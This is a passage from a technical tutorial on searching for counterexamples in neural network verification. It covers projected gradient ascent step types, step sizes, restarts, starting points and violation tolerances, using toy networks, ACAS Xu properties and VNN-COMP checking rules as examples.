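Clipping also never reverses a coordinate's direction. A coordinate that starts within its bounds and moves up may stop early at the upper bound, but it can't end lower than it began. Each coordinate therefore moves in the direction given by the sign of its partial derivative, or stays where it is. As long as the clipped step remains within one linear region, where $g$ is affine, it can't decrease $g$.

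### Two runs on the two-neuron network

Take raw-gradient steps with $\alpha = 0.1$ and start at $(0.9, 0.7)$. The inputs add up to 1.6, so the first neuron outputs 0.1 and the second 1.6:

$$y = 6 \times 0.1 - 1.6 - 0.5 = -1.5$$

Both neurons are active and the gradient is $(5, 5)$. The step adds 0.5 to each coordinate and leads to $(1.4, 1.2)$, which clipping moves to $(1, 1)$. There,

$$y = 6 \times 0.5 - 2 - 0.5 = 0.5$$

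This is positive, so $(1,1)$ is a counterexample. The search has run the network twice and computed one gradient.

Now start at $(0.6, 0.5)$. The inputs add up to 1.1, the first neuron is inactive and the gradient is $(-1, -1)$. Each step takes 0.1 off both coordinates:

| Steps taken | Point | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.5) | −1.6 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.4) | −1.4 |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.3) | −1.2 |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.2) | −1.0 |
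| 4 | (0.2, 0.1) | −0.8 |
| 5 | (0.1, 0) | −0.6 |
| 6 | (0, 0) | −0.5 |

The sixth step would lead to $(0, -0.1)$, which clipping moves to $(0, 0)$. The run is now stuck, because the second neuron's input is exactly zero and the software returns a gradient of $(0, 0)$. The other convention would give $(-1, -1)$, but the run would still be stuck, because the step would leave the box and clipping would bring the point back. Although every step raised $y$, the run ended at a local maximum on the far side of the box from the counterexamples.

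Above the line, $y = 5(x_1 + x_2) - 9.5$, which is positive when the inputs add up to more than 1.9. The counterexamples fill a small triangle at the corner $(1,1)$ that covers 0.5% of the box. A run succeeds from any start above the line, because both coordinates are then greater than 0.5 and one step takes them to $(1,1)$. The region above the line covers 12.5% of the box. A random sample has a 1 in 200 chance of being a counterexample, while a run from a random start has a 1 in 8 chance of finding one. This slightly overstates the search's advantage, since each failed run uses several evaluations, but the search still does much better.

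### Balls, polytopes and zonotopes

Only the projection changes when the allowed inputs form some other shape. For a Euclidean ball with centre $x_0$ and radius $r$, a point $p$ outside the ball returns along the straight line towards the centre:

$$P(p) = x_0 + r\,\frac{p - x_0}{\lVert p - x_0 \rVert}$$

No point of the ball is closer to $p$ than $P(p)$. For any point $y$ in the ball, the triangle inequality gives $\lVert p - y \rVert \ge \lVert p - x_0 \rVert - \lVert y - x_0 \rVert \ge \lVert p - x_0 \rVert - r$, and $P(p)$ is exactly $\lVert p - x_0 \rVert - r$ from $p$.

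A general polytope has no such formula. Its inequalities link the coordinates, so changing one coordinate changes which values the others can take. Tong and colleagues note that the nearest point is the solution of a convex quadratic program, which here minimises a squared distance subject to linear constraints. Standard solvers handle these programs reliably, but the search has to solve a new one whenever a step leaves the polytope. Clipping, by contrast, takes time proportional to the number of inputs.

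Some polytopes let the search avoid this problem. A zonotope, one of the input sets in Liu and colleagues' survey, consists of the points $x = x_0 + R\,t$, where $R$ is a fixed matrix and each coordinate of $t$ lies between −1 and 1. The search can update $t$ instead of $x$ by treating $x_0 + R\,t$ as an extra affine layer in front of the network. The gradient with respect to $t$ is $R^\top \nabla g(x)$. The allowed values of $t$ form a box, so the search can again project by clipping.

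### Raw, normalised and sign steps

The raw gradient is not the only possible step. A normalised step keeps its direction but has a fixed length, and a sign step moves every coordinate by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its derivative (a coordinate with derivative zero stays put). On the two-neuron network, all three find the counterexample from $(0.9, 0.7)$ when $\alpha = 0.1$:

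| Step | Point before clipping | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | $x + \alpha \nabla g$ | (1, 1) after one step, $y = 0.5$ |
| Normalised | $x + \alpha \nabla g / \lVert \nabla g \rVert$ | (1, 0.912) after three steps, $y \approx 0.06$ |
| Sign | $x + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla g)$ | (1, 1) after three steps, $y = 0.5$ |

The raw step is faster here only because the gradient is large. The sign version passes through $(1, 0.9)$, where $y = 0$, which the property allows, so it has to continue. From $(0.6, 0.5)$, all three end at $(0,0)$.

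In image research, PGD usually means the version with sign steps, as in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes two versions of normalised steps, one that divides the gradient by its Euclidean length and another that divides it by its largest entry.

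All of these steps go uphill, but they measure distance differently. Suppose a step $s$ may not exceed a given size, and the aim is to increase the linear approximation $\nabla g \cdot s$ as much as possible. If $\alpha$ limits the Euclidean length of $s$, the best choice is the normalised step, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If $\alpha$ limits each coordinate separately, then coordinate $i$ contributes at most $\alpha$ times the absolute value of its derivative, and the sign step achieves this maximum in every coordinate at once. The total gain is

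$$\nabla g \cdot s = \alpha \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, prove the same result for training, where the steps go downhill, and point out that the optimiser Adam reduces to sign steps when its running averages are switched off. If the limit is instead on the sum of the absolute changes, the best step changes only the coordinate with the largest derivative, by the full amount allowed. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) identifies this as a version of coordinate descent. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) uses the same limit for attacks that should alter only a few inputs, pushing inputs to their extreme values in order of the size of their derivatives.

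A box limits each coordinate separately, which suits the sign step because it moves every coordinate by the same amount. If $g$ were linear over the whole box, its maximum would be at a corner, and sign steps would move every coordinate towards that corner at the same speed. Raw steps move each coordinate in proportion to its derivative, so a coordinate whose derivative is a hundredth of another's needs a hundred times as many steps to cover the same distance. In the linear case, one very large raw step followed by clipping would also reach the corner, but on a real network the gradient is only valid near the current point. For very small boxes, even the single step of the fast gradient sign method can be enough. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports one test in which this method made a maxout network, which is also piecewise linear, misclassify 89.4% of the altered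 images.

Raw steps also depend on the units of the inputs. Suppose the distance to the intruder in an ACAS Xu property is in metres instead of feet. A metre is about 3.28 feet, so the derivative per metre is 3.28 times the derivative per foot. The raw step is then 3.28 times as large a number, and it is measured in metres, so the aircraft moves almost 11 times as far. Sign steps avoid this only if the step in each coordinate is the same fraction of that coordinate's range. In the box for property 3, the distance has a range of 300 feet and the heading a range of about 0.04 radians. With a sign step of 0.1 in both, crossing the distance range would take 3,000 steps, while a single step would overshoot the heading range. Mapping the box to the unit cube first, as DNNF does, solves the problem.

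The size of the gradient also varies a great deal between networks and can grow or shrink with every layer. Tong and colleagues added a normalised step to their algorithm for cases where the gradient becomes too small. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the step types on image classifiers and searched for the best step size for each. It tried sizes between 0.2 and 2 times the largest change allowed to a pixel for sign steps, and from 1 to at least 30,000 for raw steps.

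When the allowed inputs do not form a box, a sign step can decrease the function being maximised, even if that function is linear. Suppose the allowed inputs satisfy $2x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, the function to maximise is $g = 10x_1 + x_2$, and the search is at $(0, 0)$, where $g = 0$. A sign step of size 0.1 leads to $(0.1, 0.1)$, and the nearest allowed point is $(-0.02, 0.04)$, where $g = -0.16$. A raw step of size 0.01 ends at $(0.016, -0.032)$ after projection, where $g = 0.128$. When $g$ is linear, a raw or normalised step from an allowed point, followed by Euclidean projection, never decreases $g$ on any convex set. Sign steps have the same guarantee on a box because clipping treats each coordinate separately.

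Yang and colleagues' results on image classifiers mostly favour sign steps over raw ones, though not by much. On one CIFAR-10 network they recorded the accuracy that remained after each step and the share of pixel values that had reached a bound. The third method in the table, which they call raw gradient descent (RGD), is their own:

| Method | Accuracy after 1 step (%) | Accuracy after 7 steps (%) | At a bound after 7 steps (%) |
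|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 65.51 | 43.19 | 86.9 |
| Raw | 58.74 | 44.54 | 59.1 |
| RGD | 55.65 | 42.88 | 70.6 |

Raw steps gave the stronger attack at first, as measured by lower accuracy, but they hardly moved many pixels from their starting values, and sign steps overtook them at the fourth step. Some of the early difference may be due to the starting points, since sign runs began at random points and raw runs at the original image. In a wider comparison, sign steps beat raw steps in 15 of 19 combinations of network and box size. The largest gap was about 5 percentage points, and most were below 1.5.

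Yang and colleagues explain the advantage of sign steps with a theorem about ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The theorem gives an upper bound on the gain from a step, and this bound grows with the distance each coordinate moves. It therefore limits what a tiny movement can gain but doesn't guarantee that a large one will gain much.

They also blame the clipping. When a raw step takes a coordinate far past its bound, clipping discards the excess, and a weak gradient in the opposite direction can pull the coordinate off the bound at the next step. RGD keeps the unclipped point $h$ in memory and clips only a copy, at which it computes the gradient:

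$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, \nabla g(\mathrm{clip}(h))$$

With RGD, a coordinate that has gone far past its bound has to undo the excess before its clipped value changes. This could slow the search if it enters a linear region where the coordinate should reverse direction. RGD matched or beat sign steps in all 19 comparisons, though it has to store one extra vector. Yang and colleagues tested images with thousands of inputs, so their results are weak evidence of which step is best for the five inputs of ACAS Xu.

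## How should the step size, the number of steps and the starting points be chosen?

The right step size depends on how wide the set of counterexamples is, which nobody knows in advance. Long steps can jump over the counterexamples, and short ones may not get there before the run ends. Both failures occur on a network with one input, two hidden neurons and the output

$$y = 0.05 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.37) - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.37 - x) = 0.05 - |x - 0.37|$$

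The box is $[0,1]$ and the property says that $y$ is at most 0, so $g = y$. The graph is a tent with its peak at 0.37, and the counterexamples lie between 0.32 and 0.42. The slope is 1 on the left of the peak and −1 on the right, so raw, normalised and sign steps are all the same. There is no other local maximum to trap the search, so any failure comes from the step size. From a start at 0:

| Step size | Points visited | Result |
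|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, ... | Never succeeds |
| 0.05 | 0.05, 0.10, ..., 0.30, 0.35 | Succeeds on step 7, $y = 0.03$ |
| 0.001 | 0.001, 0.002, ..., 0.321 | Succeeds on step 321, $y = 0.001$ |
| 0.25, halved after the first overshoot | 0.25, 0.5, 0.375 | Succeeds on step 3, $y = 0.045$ |

With the long step size, the search alternates forever between two points where $y$ is −0.07 and −0.08. The shortest step size would eventually succeed, but a search limited to 100 steps would stop at $y = 0.1$.

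A shorter step can do worse than a longer one, even when there is plenty of time. A step of 0.2 lands on 0.4 on the second step, while 0.15 ends up alternating between 0.3 and 0.45. Only steps shorter than 0.1 work from any starting point, because they can't jump over an interval 0.1 wide. In general, $T$ sign steps of size $\alpha$ move a coordinate by at most $T\alpha$. To cross a box of width $w$ without jumping over an interval of width $d$, a run needs $\alpha < d$ and $T\alpha \ge w$, and so more than $w/d$ steps. Choosing a fixed step therefore requires guessing $d$. Halving the step during the search avoids this, because the search tries long steps first and shorter ones only when the long ones stop helping.

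### Fixed steps and automatic halving

A rule of thumb in image research, usually traced to Mądry and colleagues' PGD paper, sets the step size to $2.5\,r/T$, where $r$ is half the width of the box. The $T$ steps together cover 1.25 times the width, so a run can cross the box with a fifth of its steps left. On the tent, $T = 100$ gives a step size of 0.0125, and the run succeeds on step 26. With $T = 5$ the rule gives 0.25, the step size that never succeeds. A run with few steps can still jump over the counterexamples, even though it can cross the box.

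Croce and Hein found that a fixed step has a further drawback on image networks. The loss stops improving after a few iterations unless the step is extremely small, and those very small steps don't give better results in the end. Running the attack for ten times as long may therefore achieve almost nothing. Their alternative, Auto-PGD or APGD, needs only the number of steps. It starts with a step as wide as the whole box and halves it when progress is poor. For a box, each iteration computes

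$$z = \mathrm{clip}\big(x_k + \eta\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla g(x_k))\big)$$

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x_k + 0.75\,(z - x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the current step size. The last term is momentum, which carries over a quarter of the previous movement. At certain checkpoints, APGD halves $\eta$ if either of these holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised $g$.
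- The last checkpoint left $\eta$ unchanged, and the best value of $g$ hasn't improved since.

After halving the step, the search returns to the best point found so far. The checkpoints start 22% of the way through the run and then get closer together. In a run of 100 steps, they fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At most seven halvings can come early enough to affect the search, so the step never falls below 1/128 of the width.

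On the tent, a 100-step APGD run from 0 soon settles into alternating between about 0.29 and 0.71. After the first halving of the step size, it alternates between about 0.28 and 0.58, and soon after the second halving it lands almost exactly on the peak, at step 44. With 25 steps in total, the checkpoints come sooner and the search succeeds at step 14. Both runs are much slower than halving at the first overshoot, which took three steps. APGD is designed to take large steps for longer so that it can find better regions elsewhere in the box, but the tent has none. Croce and Hein saw the same pattern on image networks, where runs with more steps improved more slowly but ended higher.

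APGD was compared with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks. The fixed steps were 1/20, 1/8 or the whole of the box's width, each with and without momentum. With the margin loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 37 networks. It lowered average accuracy to 49.46%, compared with 50.42% for the best single version, which used momentum and a step of 1/8 of the width. APGD did worse mostly on networks whose defences made the gradient uninformative, where the largest fixed step worked best. The gain of about one percentage point is modest. For someone testing a new network, the larger benefit is probably that they don't have to try several step sizes.

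### Adam

The optimiser Adam adjusts its steps continuously. For each coordinate it keeps a running average $m$ of the derivatives and a running average $q$ of their squares. With the usual settings, and $v$ for the current derivative, it computes

$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,v, \qquad q \leftarrow 0.999\,q + 0.001\,v^2, \qquad x \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\left(x + \alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat q}}\right)$$

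The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat q}$ removes the scale of the gradient, as a sign step does. When the derivative keeps changing sign, its recent values cancel in $m$ and the step shrinks.

On the tent, Adam with $\alpha = 0.25$ visits 0.25, 0.5, 0.566, 0.539, 0.458 and 0.341, and the last is a counterexample. Sign steps of the same size never find one. But Adam's average of squared gradients adapts slowly. In a run of 100 steps it still gives weight to the earliest gradients, so the search takes very short steps after moving from a steep linear region to a much flatter one.

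### Steps that match the linear regions

In a ReLU network, the search can also calculate a step size directly, as the distance to the edge of the current linear region. If a hidden neuron's input is $h$ and changes at rate $r$ along the gradient, the neuron switches on or off at a distance of $-h/r$. The smallest positive distance over all neurons is the distance to the edge. From 0 on the tent, that distance is 0.37, and a step of that length reaches the peak.

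Tong and colleagues use this calculation to correct steps that have become too short. Their variant estimates how many linear regions the planned step would cross. If the number is too small, it takes a longer step based on the distance to the edge. The calculation can double the computation per step. In tests on randomly initialised networks, the variant did no better than ordinary steps with 10 inputs but clearly better with 100 or 1,000. It did worse on networks with two hidden layers and best on those with six or eight. ACAS Xu networks have few inputs but six hidden layers, so it's hard to say which result would apply to them.

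The comparison also shows how much tuning ordinary gradient steps need. Before the main runs, Tong and colleagues tried 45 combinations of step size, restart noise and patience for five minutes each on five networks, or almost 19 hours of computing for each algorithm and network size. They multiplied the raw gradient by step sizes between 0.001 and 5. In a separate test on a network with 1,000 inputs and six hidden layers, multipliers of 5 and 50 were too small for ordinary steps to converge well, while 50,000 was too large. Part of the variant's advantage on deep networks may therefore come from the step sizes tried for ordinary gradient steps being too small.

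### One step size per coordinate

The sides of an ACAS Xu box have different units and very different lengths, so each coordinate needs its own step size. The simplest choice is a fixed fraction $s$ of the side:

$$\alpha_i = s\,(u_i - l_i)$$

For property 3 and $s = 1/8$, this gives:

| Input | Width of the box | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder | 300 feet | 37.5 feet |
| Angle to intruder | 0.12 radians | 0.015 radians |
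| Intruder's heading | about 0.042 radians | about 0.005 radians |
| Speed of ownship | 220 feet per second | 27.5 feet per second |
| Speed of intruder | 240 feet per second | 30 feet per second |

Scaling each input by its full range, a common practice before training, doesn't solve the problem. The box for property 3 covers more than a sixth of the ownship's speeds up to 1,200 feet per second but less than 1% of the full circle of headings. After scaling, the box's speed side is still nearly 30 times as long as its heading side. A step of an eighth of the speed side would move the heading from one bound to the other whenever the sign of the heading's gradient changed.

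Sign steps with these sizes are identical to sign steps of size $s$ after mapping the box to the unit cube. Raw steps change more. If $w_i$ is the width of side $i$, the derivative with respect to the cube's coordinate is $w_i$ times the original one, and mapping the step back multiplies it by $w_i$ again. The original coordinate therefore moves by

$$\alpha\, w_i^2\, \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}$$

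The units now cancel, so choosing feet or metres for the distance doesn't affect the result. But a coordinate with a small derivative still moves slowly. Adam corrects this by dividing each coordinate's derivative by its typical size, though it still needs the cube, or a separate $\alpha_i$ for each side, to account for the widths.

### How many restarts?

A better step size can't help a run that starts on the wrong hill, but another starting point can. If a share $p$ of starting points leads to a counterexample, $k$ independent random starts find at least one with probability

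$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each start succeeds independently with probability $p$, the search needs $k = \log(1-c)/\log(1-p)$ starts, rounded up, to succeed with probability at least $c$. For $c = 0.95$ and small $p$, this is roughly $3/p$.

In the two-neuron network from the previous section, ascent succeeds from 1/8 of the box, so 23 starts give a 95% chance of success. Only 0.5% of the box consists of counterexamples, so sampling without ascent needs 598 points for the same chance. The difference in computation is smaller than the difference between 23 and 598, because a failed run takes about seven steps on average to reach $(0,0)$, and computing the gradient takes about as much computation as running the network. Twenty-three failed runs therefore take about as much computation as 320 samples, a little over half of what sampling needs.

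The gap between ascent and random sampling widens quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose, as an invented example, that the counterexamples span a tenth of each side of the box, and the starting points from which ascent succeeds span half of each side. With five inputs, the successful starting points make up $1/2^5$ of the box and the counterexamples $1/10^5$. A 95% chance of finding a counterexample then takes 95 ascent runs or about 300,000 random samples. With ten inputs, it takes about 3,000 runs or 30 billion samples. Ascent with restarts also becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, but at a much larger number than random sampling does.

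The number of gradient computations is the number of steps per run multiplied by the number of restarts, so for a fixed budget, longer runs mean fewer starts. On the tent with a step size of 0.05, the slowest start, at 1, needs 12 steps, and any steps beyond that would be wasted. In the two-neuron network, a run that reaches $(0,0)$ never leaves it. It is usually better to end a run that has stopped improving and use the remaining steps for a new one.

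Tong and colleagues restart the search from the best point so far, with random noise added, once the search has accumulated a set number of tiny improvements without a new overall best. This outperformed plain projected gradient ascent in their tests, probably because the plain version stayed at a local maximum. Such restarts aren't independent, so the formula above doesn't apply. On the two-neuron network, a search restarted from $(0,0)$ with a small amount of noise would return to $(0,0)$.

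### Where to start

The usual choice is to draw each coordinate of a starting point uniformly at random between its bounds. This keeps the restart formula valid and requires no knowledge of the network. However, random points can leave gaps, and a Sobol sequence fills the box more evenly. Ladner and colleagues describe SobolBox, a search tool in the 2026 competition that begins with such a sequence. Its generator works for networks with up to 21,201 inputs.

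Corners are also natural starting points, because a linear function over a box has a maximum at a corner. In the two-neuron network, trying all four corners finds the counterexample at $(1,1)$ without taking a step. Five inputs give only 32 corners, but 30 inputs give more than a billion. Starting only at the centre takes less computation, but it isn't enough in the two-neuron network, where a run from $(0.5, 0.5)$ ends at $(0,0)$.

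Starting points that are well spread in the box may produce nearly the same output. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, spread out the outputs instead. For each restart, their method draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every output score, takes two sign steps that increase the weighted sum of the scores, and starts the ordinary attack from the resulting point. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average distance between the outputs of two such starts was 6.41, compared with 0.38 for uniform starts. Two steps of ordinary PGD raised the distance only to 0.43, so the larger increase comes from the random weights.

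The two-neuron network shows how this can help. It has one output, so a negative weight makes the search go downhill first. From $(0.6, 0.5)$, two downhill sign steps of 0.15 lead to $(0.9, 0.8)$, on the far side of the valley, and ordinary ascent then reaches $(1,1)$. A positive weight would take the search towards $(0,0)$ sooner.

In the main experiment, Tashiro and colleagues took two steps away from PGD to pay for the new starts, so both methods did the same amount of work. With 20 restarts, the accuracy that remained under attack was:

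| Network | Uniform starts (%) | Output-diversified starts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.31 | 90.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.06 | 44.45 |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 43.5 | 42.3 |

The CIFAR-10 result took 400 gradient computations per image. The ordinary PGD attack in Gowal and colleagues' comparison took 180,000 to reach almost the same result, 44.51%. Tashiro and colleagues suspect that the gain on MNIST is small because that network is less non-linear, but this is hard to reconcile with Gowal and colleagues' finding that the MNIST network is far from linear around its images. The method is easy to apply to safety properties because it needs only the network's outputs and their gradients. But these three networks are image classifiers, and an ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, so uniformly sampled starting points may already cover its input box well.

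Ranking random points by $g$ is a sensible way to decide which starts to try first, since evaluating a point takes much less computation than a run. But starting only from the highest-scoring point can discard the only starts that work, because that point may be on a hill whose peak is not a counterexample. In the two-neuron network, $(0.2, 0.1)$ scores −0.8 and $(0.9, 0.7)$ scores −1.5, yet only the second leads to a counterexample. A single run from the best of ten random points succeeds about a third of the time, compared with 1 in 8 for a run from one random point and 74% for runs from all ten.

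### What current tools use

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, has a documented set of values in its MATLAB interface. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions* lists these defaults:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Steps | 100 |
| Restarts | 64 |
| Step size | 1/8 of the box's width |
| Decay factor | 0.99 |
| Stop at the first counterexample | Yes |
| When to run PGD | Before the attempt at a proof |

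The step is the same fraction of the width as the best fixed step in Croce and Hein's tests. If the decay applies after every step, the last step is 37% as long as the first, or about 1/22 of the width. This is much larger than APGD's limit of 1/128, but the search still succeeds on the third step on the tent. The interface also offers output-diversified starts, though not by default. Another option, also off by default, scales the step by the bounds of the input data, which presumably matters when a user replaces the default step size with a single number.

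By the restart formula, 64 random starts give a 95% chance of success if ascent works from at least 4.6% of the box. Harder problems need more starts. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* uses 10,000, which lowers the share of the box needed for the same chance to 0.03%, and runs PGD after a first attempt at a proof. With 100 steps per run, this could mean a million gradient computations, but an ACAS Xu network is so small that a graphics card can process thousands of starts at once. zhouxingshi's configuration *GenBaB / ml4acopf /config.yaml* uses 100 restarts for a power-grid benchmark. Anyone who compares PGD results between benchmarks should therefore check the settings as well as the tool.

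By contrast, NeuralSAT, which finished fourth in 2026, needs no parameter tuning and runs as it is on a wide range of the competition's benchmarks, according to its developers in Ladner and colleagues' report. The report gives no step size or number of restarts for NeuralSAT or SuperSimple, so it provides no baseline settings to copy from either tool.

Even a large amount of computation can fail to find a counterexample that exists. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks with known counterexamples. Unlike ordinary training, theirs deliberately made these counterexamples hard to find. They ran PGD during training with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps and taught the network to classify correctly the points that PGD found. They then kept only the counterexamples that were missed by PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps (five million gradient computations per problem)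 and by a set of other attacks that included APGD. Across 26 networks, 206 counterexamples remained.

Zhou and colleagues planted each counterexample near a corner of its box, with every coordinate within 1% of the box's width of a bound. Their smallest networks have ten inputs, so each box has 1,024 corners. Starting once from each corner would take about as many runs as their 1,000 random restarts, and one of them would start very close to the planted counterexample. The ascent might still move away from it, but for these networks the choice of starting points could matter more than another 1,000 random restarts.

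## Which tolerances does the search need, and when is a violation real?

The search needs a stopping tolerance and a violation tolerance, and more restarts don't make up for setting either one too large. The stopping tolerance ends a run when a step moves the point, or raises $g$, by less than a set amount. If it is too large, the search abandons good runs and misses counterexamples. The violation tolerance is the error allowed when checking whether a point breaks the property. If it is too large, the search reports points that don't break the property.

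### Both tolerances on a nearly flat network

Take a network with one input, the box $[0,1]$ and the output

$$y = 0.001x - 0.0005$$

where $y$ above 0 is unsafe, so $g = y$. Every $x$ above 0.5 is a counterexample, which makes half the box unsafe. But the gradient is only 0.001, so a raw step with $\alpha = 0.1$ moves $x$ by 0.0001. From a start at 0.45:

| Step | Run ends when | Result |
|---|---|---|
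| Raw, 0.1 | $x$ moves by less than 0.001 | Stops after one step at 0.4501, none found |
| Raw, 0.1 | $y$ rises by less than 0.000001 | The same |
| Raw, 0.1 | Never | Succeeds on step 501 |
| Sign, 0.1 | $x$ moves by less than 0.001 | Succeeds on step 1 at 0.55 |

Multiplying the output by 1,000 leaves the property unchanged, because the sign of $y$ stays the same. The raw gradient step then moves the input by 0.1 and immediately reaches a counterexample. The effect of a fixed stopping tolerance therefore depends on the scale of the output, which is irrelevant to safety.

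Sign steps avoid most of this, because a movement test then ends the run only when the point can hardly move any more. But the test never ends a run that alternates between two points, as happened with long steps on the tent in the previous section. For that case, the search can stop when the best value of $g$ hasn't risen at all for, say, 20 steps. This rule doesn't depend on the scale either.

The violation tolerance causes the opposite error. At $x = 0.45$, $y$ is −0.00005 and the property holds. A check that accepts any $y$ above −0.0001 as a violation wrongly accepts this point, along with every other $x$ between 0.4 and 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.0005, it would accept every point in the box except 0. In the version with the output multiplied by 1,000, a tolerance of 0.0001 wrongly accepts only the points between 0.4999 and 0.5. Where $y$ is linear in $x$, the false alarms extend a distance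 equal to the tolerance divided by the slope, so even a tiny output tolerance can cause false alarms across a tenth of the box.

The ascent doesn't need a violation tolerance, since it can test whether $g(x) > 0$. Verifier developers and competition organisers have introduced one to guarantee that a verifier finishes and to allow for rounding errors.

### δ-counterexamples in Charon

Without a tolerance, Charon, the verifier that tries PGD, then a proof, and splits the box if both fail, might never finish. Suppose there are two classes, and the true class's score exceeds the other's by $|x - 1/3|$ on the box $[0,1]$, which a ReLU network can compute. The scores tie at $x = 1/3$, and Charon counts a tie as a violation. PGD can't reach that point exactly because $1/3$ has no finite binary expansion. No proof can succeed on the piece that contains $1/3$ either, however small it is.

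Anderson and colleagues therefore relax the test. For a true class $c$ and a number $\delta > 0$, they define a δ-counterexample as a point $x$ in the box where some other class $j$ satisfies

$$z_c(x) - z_j(x) \le \delta$$

In terms of the margin loss, this means $g(x) \ge -\delta$. In the example, $\delta = 0.001$ lets Charon stop as soon as PGD comes within 0.001 of $1/3$.

Their theorems say that, with this test, Charon always terminates on a box of finite diameter (the largest distance between two of its points), and that it returns either a proof or a δ-counterexample. This property is called δ-completeness. The theorems need two assumptions:

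- There is a factor $\lambda < 1$ such that both pieces of every split have a diameter less than $\lambda$ times that of the region before the split.
- The proof procedure encloses all the outputs of a region in a larger, simpler set. For each network there is a constant $M$ such that the diameter of this enclosure is less than $M$ times the diameter of the region.

To prove this, let $D$ be the diameter of the original box. After $k$ splits, a piece has a diameter below $\lambda^k D$, and its enclosure has a diameter below $M\lambda^k D$, which is less than $\delta/2$ after enough splits. If PGD then returns a point where $c$ leads every other class by more than $\delta$, each score elsewhere in the enclosure differs by less than $\delta/2$, so the lead shrinks by less than $\delta$ and stays positive, and verification succeeds on this piece. If the lead at PGD's point is $\delta$ or less,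 the point is a δ-counterexample. Charon finishes in both cases, and the argument works for any point in the piece, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how well PGD searches.

To enforce the first assumption, splits must never cut along the edge of a region, and they must alternate among its sides. Anderson and colleagues consider the assumption easy to enforce through the first requirement, but if every split cuts the same side, the diameter never falls below the length of the longest other side.

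The tolerance $\delta$ that guarantees termination can also cause false alarms. If we raise the lead in the example to $|x - 1/3| + 0.0005$, the property holds everywhere. With $\delta = 0.001$, Charon still reports a violation once PGD comes within 0.0005 of $1/3$, because it tests PGD's point before it attempts a proof. Anderson and colleagues call the conditions for such false alarms pathological and point out that $\delta$ can be as close to 0 as the user likes. But a smaller $\delta$ can require more splitting. If each split halves the diameter, making $\delta$ ten times smaller adds three or four levels of splitting in the worst case. Each level can double the number of pieces, so there may be 8 or 16 times as many.

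A user can also evaluate $g$ at the returned point without any tolerance. If the violation disappears, the point is not a counterexample, and the property remains undecided.

### How VNN-COMP checks a counterexample

The verification competition used to allow a fixed tolerance on the constraints of each problem. Ladner and colleagues point out that relaxing the constraints changes the problem. Suppose the nearly flat network from the earlier example now has the input box $[0, 0.45]$. The property holds, so *unsat* is correct. But with an output tolerance of 0.0001, the input 0.45 passes as a counterexample, so *sat* is correct too. The rules could therefore accept contradictory answers from two tools.

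In the 2025 competition, some inputs were valid counterexamples on one machine but caused no violation on another, as Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*. The organisers published two sets of results, one with zero tolerance and one with a small tolerance, which differed only in the order of fifth and sixth place. They also ignored the outputs that tools submitted with their counterexamples. Some of these outputs were missing, and others differed from what the organisers computed from the same inputs (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

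For 2026, the organisers separated the input from the output. The networks come as ONNX files, a standard exchange format, and the organisers run each submitted input through version 1.26.0 of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes such files. They check the input against the box with no tolerance at all, and sort the results as follows:

| Input | Recomputed output | Class | Points | Can refute another tool's *unsat*? |
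|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the box | In the unsafe set | Correct | 10 | Yes |
| In the box | Meets the unsafe set's constraints only within 0.0001 | Correct with tolerance | 10 | No |
| Anything else | | Incorrect | −150 | No |

The middle class exists because a mathematically valid counterexample near the boundary can fail the organisers' check, and a tool that finds one shouldn't lose 150 points because of rounding alone.

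On the box $[0, 0.45]$, the tool that submits 0.45 and the tool that proves the property now each get 10 points, although only the proof can count as a correct verdict on the problem. The tolerance is also absolute, so its effect depends on the scale of the network's outputs. On the nearly flat network, it's a tenth of the whole output range. In a network whose scores are around 1,500, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so the tolerance wouldn't cover an error in the last binary digit.

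Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so its output isn't the exact value that many verifiers analyze, and the details of the computation can change the class of a point extremely close to the boundary. Fixing the software makes the competition's decisions reproducible, but they still depend on that software. They could also depend on the hardware, because the check runs on whichever machine the tool's team chose. The 2026 teams used two kinds of processor, so in principle the same input could be classified differently for different tools.

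### The same network can give different outputs

Most neural network software stores numbers in single precision, with 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Each operation rounds its result, so the order of the operations matters. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use the sum

$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$$

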